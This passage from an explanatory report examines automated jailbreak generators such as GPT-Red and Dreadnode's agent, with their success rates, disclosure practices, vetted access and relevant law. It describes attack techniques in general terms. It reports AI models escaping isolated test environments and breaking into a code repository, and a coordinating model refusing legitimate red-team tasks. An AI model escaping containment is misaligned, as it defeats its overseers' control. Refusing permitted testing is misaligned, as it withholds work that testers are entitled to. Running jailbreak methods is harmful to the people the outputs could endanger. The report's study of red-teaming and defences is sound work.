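None of the studies or company documents discussed here reports a confirmed case of a criminal using an adaptive attack generator. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of them was designed to find such cases. These attacks may also be hard to identify, since a provider can see that a user tried 20 versions of a request but can't necessarily tell whether a person or a program wrote them.

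OpenAI mentions real attacks on deployed products as one source of developers' training data, but doesn't describe the tools the attackers used. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents automated testing as a way to fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. This shows that OpenAI expects such attacks, but the article doesn't document any that used an attack generator.

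Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real-world harm from jailbroken models was limited, if there was any. They based this on sources from 2023 and 2024, when AI agents could do much less, so their claim is a poor guide to the present. Their example of physical danger is a robot dog that other researchers had jailbroken. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on GPT-Red, *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), which describes harm that GPT-Red could cause if someone misused it. The entry's text is partly machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official view.

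Attack generators, like tools for breaking into computer networks, could be useful to both attackers and defenders. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI accepts that AI tools for defending computer systems are also useful to criminals. Jailbreaking a commercial model differs from network hacking because the attack passes through the provider's own servers, where the provider can detect it and close the account. Indirect injection is closer to network hacking, because the attacker can plant the text on a web page and wait for someone else's agent to read it. The provider can't detect attacks on an open model running on the criminal's own computer, but the criminal can also remove the model's safety training and may then not need to jailbreak it.

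## Deciding who gets the tools and the attacks they find

Anyone who builds an attack generator has to decide what to do with the written method, the code, any trained model and the attacks the generator finds. The projects discussed here have all published their methods in some detail, but they differ in how they handle the rest and whom they warn first.

### OpenAI's private attacker

OpenAI calls its red-teaming models "internal-only". It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that the malicious capabilities it trained into GPT-Red stay "out of the hands of adversarial actors". The Next Web reported that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to give anyone else access, but the company's announcement doesn't go that far.

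OpenAI has published some details, including the training method and the text of one attack that worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on GPT-5.6. While new safeguards were still being tested, it also disclosed the flaws that GPT-Red had found in the vending-machine agent.

Keeping an attack secret may not stop others from finding it. One of the attacks GPT-Red discovered was an injection that imitates the target's own reasoning. After MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) first appeared, researchers unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine that they had developed a very similar attack at about the same time. It was part of their winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and updated its paper to acknowledge their work.

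Although OpenAI kept GPT-Red private, other people found this kind of attack by studying a model that OpenAI had released. One case isn't enough to tell how many of GPT-Red's other attacks outsiders would find. In the dispute, OpenAI compared the date it discovered the attack with the date of the other team's blog post, not the date of that team's discovery. A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check OpenAI's date.

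### What other projects release

Zhang and colleagues published the code for MT-JailBench, which lets users combine parts of different attacks. They acknowledge that someone could use their analysis to build stronger attacks, but argue that developers need systematic tests to build defences that still work when an attacker adapts.

Other projects publish their code but hold back the attacks. *REPRO* (2026) and *ATTCK-R* (2026) both describe jailbreak generators that store libraries of approaches. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a trained attacker whose weights the researchers intend to release to anyone. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tests existing jailbreaks on small models that the researchers trained themselves.

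| Project | Released or promised | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| *REPRO* | Code, strategy library, starting prompts, judge settings | Full collection of attacks, except to affected developers who ask |
| *ATTCK-R* | Code, testing software, library of tactics | Harmful details in the sample conversations |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | Code, settings, benchmark, a few redacted examples | Full database of successful templates |
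| *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* | Code and trained attacker | Collection of attack prompts and the target's replies |
| Owiredu-Ashley | General approach behind the successful attacks | Exact prompts, except to researchers who ask |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | Code, target models, the verdict on each prompt | Text of the prompts and the replies |

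The researchers who plan to release their trained attacker say they will hold back its prompts because using them "requires no technical skill or compute". That is a good reason, but running the attacker also takes little skill, only suitable hardware and a goal. REPRO's developers say that people can use the released code to generate their own attacks. Doing so can be as cheap as it was with AutoRISE. Holding back a collection of attacks therefore stops people who can't run a program, while everyone else has to spend some time and a little money to generate their own.

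Collections of attacks also go out of date faster than the code that generates them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another trained separately with the same data recipe. Most of these projects release the code and withhold the attacks, which gives criminals the part that stays useful longer but also gives other researchers what they most need to repeat the work.

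A project can let others check its success rates without giving them a list of attacks, as the last row of the table shows. It releases each verdict with an identification number and the prompt's source, which is enough to recalculate the rates. Others can't check whether the judge was right, because that requires the replies.

### 674 attacks in three hours

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built by the security company Dreadnode that runs existing attacks for people who don't want to write code. The operator types a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, such as translating it. It then writes and runs a program, scores the replies and sorts the results by severity.

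In the study's main test, one operator used the agent to attack Llama Scout, an open Meta model, without writing any code. The agent completed 674 attacks across 68 goals in about three hours, using TAP, Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but their detailed results suggest a lower one.

| Result | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 (59.5%) |
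| Partial compliance | 20 (3.0%) |
| Refusal | 253 (37.5%) |

The 85% figure seems to come from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks got full or partial compliance, which leaves 152 findings unexplained. The results also list 152 low-severity findings, so the agent probably counted 152 refusals as findings. If so, about 60% of attacks succeeded, or 62% counting partial compliance.

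Even that figure depends on Kimi K2, which both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The researchers warn that such judges make mistakes, and they let people correct individual verdicts, but they report no comparison with human labels for this test. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* also points out that testing a mid-sized model from April 2025 reveals little about current frontier models.

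The study shows convincingly that one person can now run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. The claim in its title, that the agent shortens the work from weeks to hours, is less certain. The researchers did not time experts on the same task, and they say a full assessment takes days.

### Publishing harmful replies without telling Meta

The paper quotes some of Llama Scout's harmful replies word for word, including malware code and steps for making dangerous chemicals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication and that the work was "intended primarily for awareness and research demonstration". He had not tested whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

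Telling Meta first would have achieved less than telling a company that runs its model only on its own servers, because people who have already downloaded Llama Scout can keep using the version they have, whatever Meta changes. But Meta could have used the results to train later versions or to warn businesses that use the model.

Dheekonda's explanation also doesn't account for printing the replies in full. A description of each reply and its score would have made readers aware of the problem. The best argument for printing them is that readers can't otherwise tell whether a reply was harmful, which matters when the attacking model also judges the replies. Showing the full replies to a few independent reviewers would have addressed that concern without publishing them.

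The project also ran into the opposite problem, an overly cautious model. Dheekonda said the coordinating model sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because it took the operator's goal to be harmful. Models with strong safety training refused most often on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. The researchers chose Kimi for this reason, and a criminal can also switch to a less cautious model. A company that tests its chatbot with a cautious model may leave out the most dangerous subjects, and its report could look reassuring because the agent never made those attacks.

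### The best case for each side

The best argument for openness is that outsiders have found errors the original developers missed or had no reason to look for. Zhang and colleagues reran five published attacks under equal conditions, and the ranking changed. They could do this only because enough was public to rebuild the attacks. They also tested their hybrid of Crescendo and X-Teaming against three published defences.

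| Target | Success without a defence | Success with each of three defences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7% | 79.1% to 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 80.4% to 86.2% |

A company relying on one of these defences would want to know this, and with the code it can run the same test on its own model. Most companies that use AI can't train their own equivalent of GPT-Red. Dheekonda argues that the attack techniques are public anyway, so defenders need to be able to test their systems before criminals do. He concedes that easier tools also change the threat, because the work now requires less programming skill.

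The best argument for restriction is that nobody can take back a release, and defenders need time to respond and often fix only part of the problem. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement after about a year of work, but if the true figure is close to 23%, about one in five of these attacks still works on a model trained to resist them. People who downloaded an open model may never update it.

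The strength of both arguments depends on what a project releases. Code for a method that resembles published ones gives criminals little they can't already get, and other researchers can do a lot with it. GPT-Red would give criminals more because it needs no further training, so OpenAI has a stronger case for keeping it private, even though outsiders then can't check its results.

### Access for vetted testers

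A company can also share a tool with selected outsiders. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse. It also gave the institute "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. Models like these could solve Dreadnode's problem with refusals if the developer let testers run attacks with them.

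The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three levels of access to OpenAI's models in May 2026. The public model refused to write a working exploit for a known flaw, the model at the middle level wrote one, and GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the exploit against a test server. Anthropic restricted its comparable model, Mythos, more tightly, to about 40 organisations.

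In November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a successor. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on other outlets' reporting, mentions extra identity checks and closer monitoring of risky requests. OpenAI could in principle offer GPT-Red on similar terms.

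The published results don't yet show how well vetting works. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI's own researchers were using the model, so the result shows what it can do, but not how vetted customers use it or whether vetting keeps criminals out. Some security researchers also complain that the program's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed.

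OpenAI has a separate testing service for ordinary developers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* limits the service to code and other assets that the customer owns or has express permission to test, and points developers to Promptfoo, an open-source tool, as another option. So OpenAI doesn't treat all automated red teaming as too risky to share.

Outside assessors can also work on site at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring under rules that cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this access could repeat some of the GPT-Red tests without the model leaving OpenAI. How much the public learns would depend on what the assessors may publish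 and how soon.

### Giving developers notice and time

Researchers disagree about when they should warn developers. Zhou and colleagues reported all the weaknesses that AutoRedTeamer found before they published. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its team contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submitting the paper, and that the disclosure process was still under way at submission. The team is also releasing its prompt templates, arguing that defenders need them to see which combinations of techniques get past current filters.

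Owiredu-Ashley notified nobody, because the successful attacks used widely known approaches. Anthropic surely knew that people disguise harmful requests as academic work, but it may not have known that a particular wording still worked on Opus 4.6 at the first message, and a developer needs to know that too. REPRO's developers will share their attacks with any affected company that asks, but this helps only companies that notice the paper.

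Early notice works well for ordinary software, where a maintainer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for the Firefox flaws, and OpenAI sent 304 critical findings with proposed patches to the Linux maintainers. Fixing a language model usually takes more training, which can leave some attacks working, as the GPT-Red figures show. Delaying publication by a few months is therefore most useful if the developer trains on the attacks in that time and users then switch to the new model. None of these projects measured whether early notice or delayed publication reduced misuse.

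### Logs and isolated test environments

Dreadnode's agent records every prompt, reply, score and alteration. Records like these let people check claims. Without the detailed counts, nobody could have seen that the 85% figure probably includes refusals. The records do much less to prevent misuse, because the agent's code is public and a criminal could remove the logging. The logs also contain working attacks, so they need protection too.

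In a provider's logs, authorised testing looks much like a real attack. Help Net Security describes tools for detecting automated attack agents as underdeveloped. Registering testers' accounts in advance would help a provider recognise authorised testers, but it wouldn't identify the criminals among its other users.

The evidence for isolation is stronger. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that OpenAI models escaped from internal test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. Those models were attacking computer systems, and an attacker that can only send messages to a chatbot is much easier to contain. But GPT-Red and AutoRISE's coding agent can run programs, so their testers have to restrict what those programs can reach. The incident also shows that an environment described as isolated may not be, so testers need to try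 to break out of it before they put a capable attacker inside.

### The EU's testing duty and protection for testers

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires some developers to attack their own models. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do widespread harm. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Under Article 51, a model is presumed capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

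The Act doesn't specify how many attempts a provider must make or whether the attacker must adapt. A provider that used only a fixed list of old jailbreaks would struggle to call its methods state of the art, because adaptive attacks have often broken defences that passed fixed tests. But a single-shot generator with a large budget might well qualify.

Article 55 also lets providers keep their attacks private. They must document the testing and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks, but they don't have to publish it. Their own staff can do the testing, so OpenAI could use GPT-Red to help meet the testing requirement without letting any independent researcher examine the tool. The article doesn't give outside testers a right of access or protection from legal action.

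American testers have some protection from prosecution. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, for security research done in good faith. The policy covers people who look for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Looking for prompt injections that leak private data fits that description fairly well, but a jailbreak that produces insults may not count as a security flaw.

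The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account. In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a separate legal exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI and recommended against it, partly because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from copyright law. Outside testers are still safest with written permission from the developer, but requiring permission lets the developer choose who tests it.
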